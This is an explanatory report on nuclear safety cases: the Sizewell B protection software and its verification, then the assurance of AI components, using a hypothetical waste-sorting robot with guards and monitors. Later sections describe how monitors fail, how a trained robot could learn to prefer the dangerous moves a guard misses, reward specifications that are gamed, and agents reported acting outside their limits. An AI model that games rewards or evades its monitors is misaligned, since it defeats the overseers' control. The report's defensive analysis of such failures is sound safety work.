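For small p, the number of tests needed is close to 3/p at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. Here, 99% confidence means that a program with a failure probability of p or more would have had at most a 1% chance of passing the tests. It does not mean that there is a 99% chance that this program is good enough.

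ONR gives the same figure of about 46,000 tests for a 10⁻⁴ claim at 99% confidence, which is roughly the level of confidence it wants when testing forms part of the justification. A best estimate, at 50% confidence, would need about 7,000. Engineers used the method when they replaced a computer system at the Dungeness B power station. They ran 395 tests without a failure, enough to support a much weaker claim of 10⁻² at 98% confidence.

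Stronger claims soon become impractical to test. If each simulated demand took ten minutes, 46,050 of them would take about 320 days of continuous running. A claim of 10⁻⁷ would need 46 million tests, which would take about 875 years on one test rig.

The formula also depends on four assumptions, all of which can fail without anyone noticing:

- The demands are independent. One test must not affect the next, so engineers return the system to an identical state each time. The price is that the tests are unlikely to reveal a fault that builds up over months of running, such as memory that slowly fills.
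- The mix of demands is realistic. If small leaks make up a tenth of real demands but only a hundredth of the tests, and the program fails only on small leaks, it will look ten times better than it is.
- The program does not change. If a test finds a fault and the developers correct it, the corrected version is a different program and the count goes back to zero. The test configuration must also match the one in the plant.
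- Somebody can reliably tell a right output from a wrong one. Engineers call the means of doing this an oracle, and it is often a second program that calculates the expected response. If it misses half of the wrong outputs, the true failure probability could be twice the figure that the tests appear to support.

ONR warns that the oracle can be difficult to build, and that much of the work goes into specifying the mix of demands and building the equipment that delivers them. It therefore wants the case for software to rest mainly on standards, analysis and inspection, with statistics in support. All four assumptions are harder to satisfy for an autonomous system.

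### Sizewell B: what the computers do

Sizewell B is Britain's only operating pressurised water reactor. It was the first British reactor with a computerised primary system for shutting it down when faults occur, according to The Independent's *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (1992). The state-owned company Nuclear Electric owned the reactor at the time, and the American firm Westinghouse supplied the computers.

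The primary protection system monitors the reactor and decides whether to trip it. Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station* lists the system's inputs and calculations, which include the neutron flux (a measure of how fast the chain reaction is going), the positions of the control rods, and the margin before a layer of steam forms on the fuel. No instrument measures that margin directly, which is a good reason for using a computer. If the limits are passed, the system releases the rods into the core. It can also start the emergency safeguards, such as pumping in extra cooling water.

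Four separate channels, called guardlines, do this in parallel. Each has its own sensors, computers, cable routes and power supply, and they exchange their votes over optical fibre so that an electrical fault in one cannot damage another. Any two of the four can trip the reactor, so the system still works if one channel is out for maintenance and another breaks down. A loss of power to the system also leads to a trip. These measures protect against hardware failures, but a mistake in the software that the four channels share could still disable all of them.

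A secondary system, which contains no computers, backs up the primary one. Ulbrich (2024), in *Verlässliche Systemsoftware*, a German university lecture on dependable software, describes it as analogue circuits built from individual components. According to Hansard (1989), the official record of parliamentary debates, a minister told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary only against "the less unlikely" ones.

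### How Nuclear Electric checked the program

The program for the primary system has about 100,000 unique lines of source code, and each guardline has about another 100,000 lines of configuration and calibration data, according to an international report quoted in The Shape of Code's *Street cred has no place in guidelines for nuclear power stations* (2013). In October 1991 the government told Parliament that the regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (a forerunner of ONR), would not consent to the operation of the software without an acceptable safety case. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records that the inspectorate wanted "excellence of production", an independent design assessment and comprehensive testing. ONR uses a similar procedure today.

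Westinghouse had already checked its own work. Ulbrich puts the additional checking at about 250 person-years, roughly as much effort as Westinghouse had spent, and divides it into five activities.

| Activity | Carried out by | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering review | NNC | Reading the specifications, code and data |
| Design assessment | Nuclear Electric | Checking that the design met the system requirements |
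| Static analysis | TA Consultancy Services | Comparing the code mathematically with its specification |
| Code comparison | Nuclear Electric | Checking that the installed program matched the source code |
| Dynamic testing | Rolls-Royce and Associates | Running about 55,000 randomly generated tests |

For the static analysis, the consultants used MALPAS, a set of tools from a Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern. They analysed the program one procedure at a time, starting with those that did not call any others. For each one, they used the specification to write down what should be true before and after it ran. The tools then worked out the mathematical relationship between the procedure's inputs and outputs, and the consultants checked whether it agreed with what they had written. The analysis was laborious, and they often had to rewrite an expression before the tools could simplify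 it.

The static analysis produced about 2,000 comments, none of which identified a possible malfunction of the protection system. About 52% required no change, about 40% (some 800) led to changes in the requirements or specification, and about 8% led to non-critical changes in the code. This is good evidence about the code but less reassuring about the requirements and specification, because static analysis can only show that a program meets its specification, not that the specification is right.

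The plant, however, runs binary code, which a program called a compiler translated from the source code and engineers stored permanently on memory chips. A faulty compiler could introduce an error into a correct program. *Demonstrating Equivalence of Source Code and PROM Contents* (Pavey and Winsborrow, 1993) describes how Nuclear Electric checked the translation. Its engineers converted both versions into the language that MALPAS uses and tested whether the binary did what the source required. According to Ulbrich, they found 11 discrepancies, one of which turned out to be a serious compiler defect, and the result leaked out but was never officially published. If Ulbrich is right, reading the source code would not have revealed the defect.

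*Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a purpose-built rig for the dynamic tests, connected to a representative set of the protection equipment. By the formula above, 55,000 tests without a failure would support a claim of about 8 × 10⁻⁵ at 99% confidence, slightly better than ONR's limit, if the four assumptions held.

### What was in dispute

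Critics doubted that any amount of checking could justify relying on a program of that size, though few accused Nuclear Electric of careless work. In the summer of 1992, members of the government's advisory committee on nuclear safety worried that the software would contain undetected design faults, and that the secondary system did not cover every fault for which it might then be needed. The inspectorate asked Nuclear Electric to consider extending the secondary system as a "prudent" measure. The Independent reported that a company spokesman denied the secondary system was inadequate and said the company would meet its legal duty to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable.

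The British Computer Society, the professional body for computing, took up the same point in an open letter in January 1993. *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993) reports that the society's experts called it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines. They found gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification, and suggested upgrading the secondary system. Nuclear Electric's control and instrumentation manager, Roy White, welcomed the letter but replied that the overall safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. The inspectorate noted the society's points in a reply, and in March a minister told Parliament that the inspectorate thought none of them raised safety issues beyond those already being dealt with (Hansard, 1993).

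White's reply and the society's criticism conflict less than they appear to. A safety case can tolerate imperfect software only if something else works when the software fails, so the society's doubts about the program made the quality of the secondary system more important.

### Why the simpler backup stayed

Nuclear Electric needed a second system of a different kind because the required reliability was a thousand times better than the best that ONR accepts from one computer-based system, and nobody could test for it directly. ONR gives the requirement for the two protection systems together as 10⁻⁷, typically made up of 10⁻³ for the primary and 10⁻⁴ for the secondary. (Ulbrich gives a stricter design target of 10⁻⁴ for the primary, but a design target can be more ambitious than the claim in the safety case.)

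Multiplying 10⁻³ by 10⁻⁴ is valid only if the two systems do not tend to fail on the same demands. ONR regards whether this holds for two complex programs as an open question, despite significant research. The argument is much easier for a program and a simple analogue circuit, because the circuit has no software that could contain the same mistake and engineers can analyse its behaviour far more completely. According to ONR, the Sizewell B justification relied on the claim that the secondary system was simple and hardware-based.

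The same arithmetic shows why the backup could cover fewer faults. For a fault expected once in ten years, the primary system alone would fail to shut down the reactor about 10⁻¹ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴ times a year, the level ONR calls unacceptable for accidents with very large off-site doses. With both systems, the figure falls to 10⁻⁸. For a fault expected once in 10,000 years, the primary system alone already gives 10⁻⁷. This works only if the analysts have estimated the frequencies correctly, and the advisory committee worried that some faults left to the primary system alone might be more frequent than estimated.

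Sizewell B began generating in February 1995, and its operator hopes to run it until 2055, according to ONR (2025). The plant's record provides limited evidence of the software's reliability because a protection system rarely has to act. Even 100 real demands without a failure would only support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the probability of failure is below about 3 in 100 per demand. In 1997, the Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations said that safety-critical computers in general had worked well in service, but for too short a time to rule out a catastrophic design fault.

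Hinkley Point C, now under construction in Somerset, follows much the same pattern. Its main protection system is computer-based, and ONR (2024) inspected its testing at the supplier's works in Germany. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software at Hinkley Point* (2020) reports that the engineering firm Atkins took on an independent MALPAS analysis, the largest formal proof yet attempted with those tools. The reactor design also includes a Non-Computerised Safety System, described in EDF Energy's *I&C Tools, Development Process and Substantiation*. ONR would consider two different computer-based systems instead of a computerised and a non-computerised one, but only as a special case, with an independent assessment of everything that could make them fail together.

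## Why a system that makes its own decisions does not fit the existing case

The checks on the Sizewell B protection software started from a specification. Engineers usually cannot write a complete specification for a system that makes its own decisions, which weakens much of the rest of the safety case. The way the system learned and the number of things it can do create other difficulties.

### A robot that sorts radioactive waste

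In this invented example, a robot sorts waste at an old nuclear site. It stands in a shielded cell, a room with thick concrete walls and a leaded-glass window, because the waste is too radioactive for people to handle directly. A hoist tips the contents of a storage drum onto a table: sealed cans, lengths of pipe, gloves, cables and scrap metal, often tangled together. The robot has cameras, radiation detectors and one arm with a gripper. It fills two boxes, one for low level waste and one for the more radioactive intermediate level waste. A neural network, which is a program whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights adjusted to fit examples, decides what to pick up, how to grip it and where to put it, and nobody approves the individual moves. The network's training finished before the robot entered service.

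Britain is developing a real system for this job. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *NDA launches pioneering robotics partnership to manage nuclear waste* (2025) describes Auto-SAS, a project of up to £9.5 million to separate low level from intermediate level waste at the former Oldbury power station. Sensors will categorise each item before robotic arms grasp it. The system is due to be working without radioactive material by August 2027, and a demonstration with real waste will follow. Sorting by hand is so hazardous that sites now put all mixed waste into a higher, more expensive category. According to a notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, limits on time, space and staff can also make accurate sorting impossible where the waste is.

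*Probabilistic approach to physical object disentangling* (2020) reports that Sellafield, Europe's largest nuclear site, has 69,600 cubic metres of mixed intermediate level waste to be sorted. High radiation makes accurate sensors hard to use, so the paper proposes a way to pull tangled objects apart without sensor readings.

A person makes the decisions for many nuclear robots. *Dual-Arm Telerobotic Platform for Robotic Hotbox Operations for Nuclear Waste Disposition* (2024) describes a two-armed robot that an operator controlled remotely to move a sample bottle and close its lid, using substitute waste. A safety case can treat such a robot much like a crane. The University of Birmingham's *The challenge* describes work on remote control, including a controller that lets the operator feel the forces on the robot's fingers, as well as on fully autonomous grasping.

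The fault analysis for the hypothetical robot would cover power cuts and earthquakes, as it would for any handling machine. Three more hazards come from the robot's own choices.

| Hazard | A choice that could cause it | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ruptured container | Gripping a rusty can too hard, or pulling out a pipe that has snagged one | Radioactive dust or liquid spreads through the cell and perhaps into the ventilation |
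| Blow to the cell wall | Swinging a long pipe towards the window | Damage to the shielding or seals that protect people outside |
| Waste in the wrong category | Taking an intermediate level item for a low level one | Workers and a disposal site receive a box that is more radioactive than its label |

The opposite sorting mistake, putting low level waste in the intermediate box, mostly wastes money.

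### The missing specification

A protection computer can be required to trip the reactor if the coolant flow falls below a certain figure. The robot might be required to put each item in the right box without damaging a container. People understand that requirement easily, but it does not specify what to do with a can that has a cable looped around it, or how deep a dent counts as damage.

More effort would not close this gap. Adelard points out that if engineers had a fixed method for choosing the right action for every possible input, they could probably write it as a conventional program and would not need AI.

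The training data then acts as the specification. A robot trained on recordings of skilled operators learns their good and bad habits, and nothing about situations they never met. The written requirements and the data can also disagree without anyone noticing. Other systems learn by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward, so the reward formula has to capture everything the designers want. A robot that gains a point for each item it sorts and loses fifty for each can it damages might learn to leave all the cans on the table. Adelard warns that such goals are very prone to omissions, especially in rare situations where any human reader would know what the designers meant.

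Engineers can still write a weaker specification. Adelard suggests stating the range of inputs the AI component should handle and its acceptable performance, with stricter limits on more dangerous errors. For example, the robot might be allowed to put no more than one intermediate-level item in 1,000 into the low-level box. But in design basis analysis, analysts examine one fault at a time, and they cannot tell from an average error rate which items the robot will get wrong or what else will be happening when it does.

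### Design intent and behaviour

If a conventional handling machine lifts a drum too high, an investigator can find the line of code that set the height, then trace it to the design document and the requirement. In the robot, the force of a grip comes from millions of weights that no engineer chose individually. Adelard says it is often "very difficult or meaningless" to attribute a failure to a specific part of such a model. The word "fault" is also debatable here, so Adelard uses "error" for any behaviour that does not meet the design intent.

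A trained system can also produce correct results by relying on an irrelevant feature. Adelard gives the example of a system meant to find anomalies in X-ray images, which might learn to recognise the name of the hospital that supplied most of the positive examples. Similarly, if most of the intermediate level cans in the robot's training data came from one building that used yellow lids, the robot might learn to sort by lid colour. It would score well until it handled a can from somewhere else, and an engineer who inspected the weights would probably not see the problem.

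A trained network always gives the same output for the same input, so in principle it fails like other software. Nobody can say precisely which inputs lead to failure, though, so Adelard finds it more practical to treat the failures as random. Engineers have good methods for random failures, but many of these methods trace a system's failure to failures of particular parts, which they cannot do inside the network.

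### Listing what can go wrong

A common way to look for hazards is a HAZOP, or hazard and operability study, which dates from the 1970s and began in the chemical industry. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) sets out the method. A team divides the system into nodes, each representing a function, and lists the attributes of each node, such as flow or force. It then combines these with standard guide words to prompt ideas about how the system might depart from its design. Applied to the way the robot grips an item, the guide words might produce this:

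| Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | The gripper does not close | The item stays where it is |
| More | Too much force | A can ruptures |
| Less | Too little force | A can falls |
| As well as | A second item comes up with the first | Both go into one box |
| Part of | The gripper holds only one end of a pipe | The other end swings into the wall |
| Other than | The gripper takes a different item | The wrong waste goes into the box |

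This is useful because it finds all three hazards without anyone having to understand the neural network. But HAZOP assumes that accidents come from deviations from the design or operating intention, as *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains. If the requirements are incomplete, the robot can meet all of them and still cause harm, with no deviation for HAZOP to find.

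The method also works poorly for long sequences of choices. Twenty items on a table can be picked up in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, not counting the different ways to grip them. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) warns that the number of combinations explodes when a team considers too many deviations, and that the results are questionable when the boundary of the study is too wide or vague.

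Analysts often follow a HAZOP with a fault tree, a diagram that shows how component failures combine to cause an accident. They can draw a box labelled "network chooses the wrong grip", but they cannot break it down into smaller causes. They also cannot assume that this failure is independent of the others in the tree. Adelard notes that unexpected behaviour is more likely on inputs that the training data represents poorly, such as those that arise when another component has failed. The robot may therefore be most likely to choose badly when a camera is already faulty.

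Adelard proposes extending the guide words to cover "AI pathologies", unwanted behaviours that can lead to an error. These pathologies, some of which have no visible symptoms, include hallucination (plausible but false output), confirmation bias and data drift, in which the inputs gradually move away from those in training. Which ones apply depends on the kind of AI. A program that only classifies images does not hallucinate, but it can be consistently wrong because it relies on an irrelevant feature.

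The analysis would have four steps:

1. Set the boundary of the system, which may include the training data, the operators and the suppliers as well as the machine.
2. Model the system from several viewpoints, such as its architecture, its control loops and the tasks its operators carry out.
3. Apply guide words to each model. "More" and "less" suit a flow of data, while "too much trust" might suit an operator reading the robot's display.
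4. Decide which risks to accept, and when to repeat the analysis as engineers discover new pathologies.

A guide word such as "right for the wrong reason" could have led the team to ask about the yellow lids. But Adelard lists an agreed set of pathologies and matching guide words among the research still to be done. Even a good set would only help a team find more hazards, and would not show that the team had found them all.

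### Repairs and tests

Suppose the robot crushes a rusty can during trials. In a conventional program, engineers would correct the relevant lines, then retest those functions the change could affect. For the robot, they might add pictures of rusty cans to the training data and retrain the network. This can change every weight, so the robot may now handle rusty cans well and cables badly. Adelard says nobody can currently predict the effect of such a change except in the simplest models, and that even reordering the training data can significantly alter the result. Each repair may therefore introduce new errors, so engineers have to repeat all the tests.

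Testing provides weaker evidence for an AI component than for conventional software. Testers of conventional software concentrate on boundary values, such as the exact pressure at which a valve should open, because they understand how the program behaves between them. With an AI component, they may not know where the boundaries are, and serious errors can occur far from any of them. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), an earlier study by Adelard, illustrates this with two defects that lie between neighbouring test cases and so go undetected. A robot might grip a can correctly when the can lies straight or at a right angle, but crush it when it lies at 47 degrees.

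There are far too many possible inputs to fill in the gaps. A tiny picture, 100 pixels by 100 with 256 shades of grey, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. Most are noise that no camera in the cell would ever record, but engineers have no exact way to separate out the ones that matter.

Somebody also has to judge the results. Automatic checking would need the specification that is missing, so in most applications a person has to label each test case beforehand or assess the output afterwards. ONR's strictest software claim would need 46,050 tests at 99% confidence. Judging them at two minutes each would take more than 1,500 hours, and the work would start again after each retraining. Developers often save effort by setting aside part of the training collection for testing. This shows whether the network has learned the collection, but if every yellow lid in the collection belongs to an intermediate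 level can, the tests will not reveal the mistake.

### A good plan that looks like a failure

According to Adelard, a particular problem for systems with significant autonomy is that the first moves of the best available plan may be so unusual that a person or an automatic monitor intervenes. For example, if two cans are wedged under a bent pipe, the robot might push one towards the wall, away from both boxes, so that the pipe drops clear and it can lift the other can safely. An operator who sees the arm driving a can at the wall may well press the stop button.

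An unnecessary reactor trip is expensive but normally leaves the reactor in a safe state, whereas stopping the robot halfway could leave the pipe balanced on a rusty can. The uncertainty also affects the evidence, because engineers cannot count failures during trials unless they agree on which events were failures.

### What is left of the two-part justification

Adelard expects dutyholders to justify AI components in the same way as other software, through production excellence and independent confidence-building, but finds problems with both.

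Production excellence relies on established good practice, but AI developers still work largely by experiment. A standard written for one method may soon be out of date. Following a good standard would also achieve less than it does for conventional software, because developers cannot check the weights against a design. Adelard still expects them to control their data and keep a record of every version.

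For the independent part, assessors can still use static analysis on the ordinary code that runs the network, and this is worth doing. ONR's 2021 study cites research on a robotics system in which an invalid number in a calculation could cause uncontrolled acceleration. In the waste cell, such a fault might send the arm into the window. But the analysis doesn't check whether the network makes good decisions. Assessors cannot compare most parts of a neural network with a specification, as the consultants did with each procedure at Sizewell B. Often they can only test the trained model from the outside.

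The 2021 study also found that ONR's guidance does not fully explain why it asks for two parts. The parts could be two complete assessments, either of which would be enough on its own. The second could be a targeted search for weaknesses in the first, or the first could cover the process and the second the product. Engineers have managed without an answer for ordinary software because they have long experience of which techniques work. For AI, they would need to know what each technique is meant to demonstrate before they could choose a substitute.

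Adelard concludes that, for all but the simplest applications, an AI component cannot feasibly be made as reliable as conventional software at present. This does not rule out using AI. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of AI that takes over hazardous work in a glovebox. The risk that it damages the containment may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the workers avoid.

### Three separate causes

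These difficulties, which people often attribute to "AI" as a whole, have three different causes: a large input space, learned behaviour and free choice of action. The waste robot has all three, while simpler machines have only one or two.

A camera above a conveyor belt might feed images to a hand-written program that stops the belt if a pipe is longer than a metre. The program uses no machine learning and decides only whether to stop the belt, but there are so many possible images that the programmer cannot specify the right answer for every shadow and overlapping object. Engineers can at least read the program's rules and trace a mistake to one of them.

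The camera could be replaced with four instruments, each with 100 possible readings, and a small neural network could choose between the two boxes. The network's behaviour is learned, and its weights may be hard to interpret. However, there are only 100 million combinations of readings, so a computer could test them all and record every decision. Somebody would still have to determine which decisions were right. There are only two ways to be wrong, and an analyst can enter both in the fault schedule.

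Finally, a robot with a hand-written planning program and an exact list of the items in front of it might be autonomous without using AI. It searches for the quickest sequence of moves that clears the table. Its rules are traceable, but it may still produce a plan that its designers did not foresee.

| Difficulty | Main cause |
|---|---|
| No complete specification | Large input space, and free choice when the system plans sequences |
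| Too many cases to test | Large input space |
| No trace from design intent to behaviour | Learned behaviour |
| A repair may change behaviour everywhere | Learned behaviour |
| Errors hidden between test cases | Learned behaviour combined with a large input space |
| Possible actions cannot all be listed | Free choice of action |
| A good plan may look like a failure | Free choice of action |

Adelard notes that people can understand a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, more easily than a neural network, although the tree may perform less well. Designers can sometimes remove a difficulty if they know its cause. For example, better lighting and fixed camera positions reduce the variety of images, and a robot that can only lift items straight up has fewer plans to choose from.

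### Where the proposed nuclear uses fall

Adelard divides AI systems into four levels of autonomy and gives each a relative risk in its *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a companion report for ONR.

| Level | What the AI component does | Example | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Supplies facts without suggesting an action | Finding plant documents for an operator | Low |
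| Advice | Suggests an action that a person must accept | Highlighting unusual plant readings | Low |
| Limited control | Takes simple decisions of limited scope | Adjusting the flow through one pipe | Medium |
| Full autonomy | Plans complex sequences that affect several systems | A vehicle that chooses its own route | High |

These ratings are not absolute, because advice that misleads operators about a critical decision can be very dangerous. Adelard recommends developing assurance methods for the first three levels before attempting full autonomy.

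CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC define four regions by autonomy and the significance of failure. The table shows where uses from their paper, from Adelard and from ONR's 2021 study fall, though some placements are a matter of judgement.

| | AI assists a person who decides | AI decides, with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3: help with designing or maintaining safety systems, alarms for possible faults in the reactor core | Region 4: AI-optimised control and protection algorithms, a fully autonomous protection system |
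| **Failure has little or no effect** | Region 1: document search | Region 2: a rover that explores an area |

The difference between regions 3 and 4 is whether somebody has time to check the output before anything acts on it. A month is enough to review a proposed maintenance plan, but a protection system may have to act in seconds. An autonomous crane, which the 2021 study rates as medium criticality, falls between regions 2 and 4, depending on what it lifts and what is underneath.

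Uses of AI can also be riskier than they look. The three regulators describe an AI system that recommends cutting some maintenance on a plant's turbine. Less maintenance could mean more turbine trips, which lead to reactor trips and put extra demands on the protection system. This risk is easy to miss because the turbine is not a reactor safety system, so the use seems to belong in region 1.

Adelard also considers whether anyone would notice a failure. Undetectable failures raise the rating from low to medium for a system with a minor effect on safety functions, and from medium to high for one with a significant effect.

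The waste robot is fully autonomous by Adelard's definition, but its three hazards belong in different regions. It grips a can and swings a pipe too quickly for anyone to check each move, so if the cell could not withstand the result, those decisions would be in region 4. An instrument in the cell would probably detect a ruptured can at once. An item in the wrong box looks much like an item in the right one, but staff have time to measure the box's radioactivity before it leaves the site. This puts the sorting decision closer to region 3, unless dense metal around the item hides its radiation.

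If the cell were strong enough to contain any blow or spill the robot could cause, the gripping decisions would move down towards region 2, even though the neural network would be the same. Adelard expects full autonomy to remain limited to uses that have no safety significance or where external constraints restrict what the system can do, as with a robot in an enclosed space.

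## The view that conventional safeguards should carry the safety claim

If the waste robot's cell can contain any blow or spill, people outside are safe even when the robot chooses badly. Some regulators and engineers would extend this idea to AI in nuclear plants generally. Simple, independent equipment would ensure that any choice available to an AI component is safe, so the safety case would not have to predict which one it will make. The dutyholder would then justify that equipment in the usual way.

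The main supporters of this view are CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, in their 2024 joint paper, and Adelard, in its March 2026 reports for ONR. None of them thinks it works for every use of AI.

### Why rely on the equipment around the AI

According to CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. This makes it hard to trust the component with any function that needs a stated level of reliability. They suggest that the reliability may have to come from the architecture, meaning how the component connects to the rest of the system.

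A device that limits the force of the robot's gripper is easier to justify than the robot's neural network. An engineer can specify the device in one sentence, read its circuit diagram, test it at every force that matters and look up how often similar devices fail. If engineers retrain the network, they don't have to justify the limiter again, provided that the new network can't send a command the limiter wasn't built to handle. Sizewell B's designers used similar reasoning when they backed up a complex program with a simple circuit.

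The three regulators also appeal to engineering standards that call for technology to be as simple as the job allows, so that engineers understand how it can fail and few unknown types of failure remain. Sometimes this means not using AI. Where AI is worth using, the regulators suggest pairing it with the simplest technology that can stop an unknown failure from causing harm.

Adelard sets out three claims that a dutyholder might make about an AI component:

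- The rest of the system can tolerate its failures.
- Its failures could cause harm, but other equipment or people prevent this.
- Its failures could cause harm, but the AI prevents or reduces greater risks, so the overall risk is ALARP.

One safety case can use all three for different hazards. The dutyholder might claim that the cell tolerates a spill, that a guard keeps the arm away from the window, and that an occasional sorting mistake is worth accepting to keep people away from the waste. Only the first two claims rest on conventional safeguards. For the third, the dutyholder has to know roughly how often the robot makes mistakes.

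### Limits that work whatever the AI does

In the simplest arrangement, fixed limits keep every possible output of the AI harmless, so the system can carry on as normal without checking whether the output is right. Adelard gives several ways to set such limits. The component may be able to produce only numbers within a fixed range, ordinary software may cap a value before the plant uses it, or a physical stop may keep a valve from opening far enough to exceed a certain flow rate. The robot could have a gripper motor too weak to crush a can and an arm too short to reach the window.

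The dutyholder then has to show that every combination of outputs within the limits is safe. An AI component that adjusts ten settings, each with ten permitted values, has ten billion possible combinations. Each setting may be harmless by itself, but some combination may overheat a pipe. Adelard therefore expects this approach to work only where the outputs are simple or a physical constraint provides the protection.

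Isolation is another way to make failures tolerable. A program that looks for patterns in a protection system's logs might have no connection that lets it trip the reactor or prevent a trip. But Adelard points out that somebody reads the program's diagnosis and may act on it, so the AI can still affect safety. A dutyholder that claims isolation has to check for these indirect routes as well as direct connections.

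To meet the ALARP test, the dutyholder also has to show that the AI does the job better than a conventional alternative. Harmless outputs are not enough to justify the AI, since Adelard notes that a random number generator behind the same limits would be equally harmless.

### How guards and monitors work

Limits tight enough to make everything safe may be too tight for useful work. The designer can then give the AI component more freedom and add monitors that step in when something goes wrong. A simple monitor usually cannot check whether the AI has made the best choice, so it checks something easier, such as whether the arm is still in a region known to be safe. Adelard describes three kinds of monitor.

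| Monitor | What it watches | Use on the robot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Inputs and surroundings | Stops work if the lights in the cell are too dim | Cannot easily tell whether a scene resembles the training data |
| Health | The AI component's internal state | Stops work if the network's confidence is low | Usually depends on the AI component that it is checking |
| Behaviour | Outputs and actions | Stops the arm if it moves too fast or too far | Cannot recognise every wrong output |

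Health monitors provide the weakest evidence. A network may attach a confidence of 98% to its decision about a can, but Adelard warns against treating this figure as a probability or using it in a reliability calculation. Environment monitors have a similar problem with unfamiliar inputs, because a program that compares new images with the training data depends on that data too. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such monitors. Controlling the surroundings, for example by fitting better lights and a light meter, can be easier than building a program that decides whether an image is good enough.

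A guard and a behaviour monitor might work together on the robot like this:

1. The network requests a move, such as gripping a can with a certain force and carrying it to the left-hand box.
2. The guard compares the requested force, speed and route with fixed limits, and blocks the request if it exceeds any of them.
3. If the move goes ahead, the monitor measures the actual force and position with its own sensors, because a faulty motor may not do what it was told.
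4. If a measurement gets too close to a limit, the monitor cuts power to the motors, and spring-loaded brakes hold the arm still.
5. The robot stays in that state until somebody has found the cause and decided that it can restart.

The limits need a margin because the fourth step takes time. Suppose the arm moves at one metre a second, the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to react, and the brakes need another 10 centimetres to stop it. The arm will travel 30 centimetres after crossing the line, so the line has to be at least that far from the window. If the robot is holding a pipe that sticks out by a metre, the margin must also allow for the pipe's length or, if that is unknown, the length of the longest pipe that could be in the drum.

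Adelard describes an ideal arrangement in which the operational envelope, the range of conditions in normal use, lies inside two larger regions, one where the system is safe and one where it performs well. A system that drifts out of the envelope but stays within both regions may recover by itself. Otherwise, a monitor should intervene. In practice, the region of good performance is hard to map because a neural network can fail at isolated points well inside it.

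All this assumes that the safeguards do not fail together with the AI. A guard that relies on the network's estimate of the arm's position will repeat the network's errors. The guard therefore needs its own sensors, computer and power supply, and the AI component must have no way to change the guard's settings. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that capable AI agents had acted outside their intended limits, so the dutyholder has to demonstrate the guard's independence rather than assume it.

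### How much a guard lets through

Even an independent guard sometimes fails, and how much this matters depends on how often the AI component needs stopping. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot makes one move every two minutes for 2,000 working hours a year, or 60,000 moves. Some of these would rupture a can if nothing intervened. The guard fails to stop one dangerous command in 1,000. The expected number that get through is

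dangerous commands per year × probability that the guard fails on each one.

| How often the robot gives a dangerous command | Dangerous commands per year | Number that get through per year |
|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 52 | About 0.05, or one in 19 years |
| Once an hour | 2,000 | 2 |
| On every move | 60,000 | 60 |

The guard is the same in every row. A dutyholder that knows nothing about the robot's choices has to assume the bottom row, so the safety case still needs either a bound on the AI's behaviour or a far better guard. With one dangerous command an hour, reducing ruptured cans from two a year to 0.05 would require a guard that fails no more than once in 40,000 demands. ONR accepts no claim better than one in 10,000 for any single computer-based safety system, so the dutyholder would need a guard without software, or two different guards.

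The guard does make the bound on the robot's behaviour much easier to demonstrate. With the guard, the bound is one dangerous command a week, or about one in 1,150 moves. By the formula used for testing software, about 3,500 trial moves without a dangerous command would support that figure at 95% confidence, if the formula's assumptions held. These trials would take about 115 hours. Without a guard, the robot would have to make no more than about one dangerous move in 1.2 million. Demonstrating this would take about 3.5 million trial moves, or 13 years of continuous running.

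The calculation also assumes that the guard works as well on this robot's commands as it did in its tests. Suppose the guard misses only twisting grips, which made up one in 1,000 of the dangerous commands in those tests. If the robot has learned to twist more often, and a tenth of its dangerous commands are twisting grips, the guard will miss a tenth of its dangerous commands. Even at one dangerous command a week, about five a year would get through.

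Training can make this worse. If a robot learns by trial and reward with the guard switched on, the guard interrupts only some bad moves. The robot may then learn to prefer the bad moves that the guard does not interrupt, without anything like an intention to evade it.

Once the robot is in service, the number of commands the guard blocks can provide evidence about the robot's behaviour. An operating rule could require sorting to stop if the guard blocked more than five in a month, since the safety case assumed about one a week. The count leaves out dangerous commands that the guard failed to recognise, so the dutyholder would still need to inspect the cans for damage.

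A physical limit avoids most of this arithmetic. If the gripper's motor is too weak to crush a can, it doesn't matter how often the network commands a crushing grip. The limit can still fail, for example if somebody fits a stronger motor during maintenance, but more commands don't make that more likely. The argument for conventional safeguards is therefore much stronger for a physical limit than for a guard that has to detect each dangerous command and act on it.

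### Where a simple safeguard may not be enough

Some systems have no safe state to fall back on. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so a monitor that responded to a bad cooling decision by switching the cooling off would make matters worse. Adelard thinks that a conventional system is unlikely to be able to take over an AI component's job and that control would probably pass to a person instead, which only helps if the person can take over in time. Adelard's view may be too pessimistic for some equipment, because the fallback only has to keep the plant safe, not match the AI's performance. A controller that ran every cooling pump at full speed might waste electricity but still protect the fuel.

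For other tasks, even a crude fallback is hard to find. For example, if the robot stops mid-task, it may leave a pipe balanced on a rusty can. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC accept that conventional technology cannot always intervene effectively, and that the consequences of failure may be so serious that a dutyholder would find it very hard to justify using AI.

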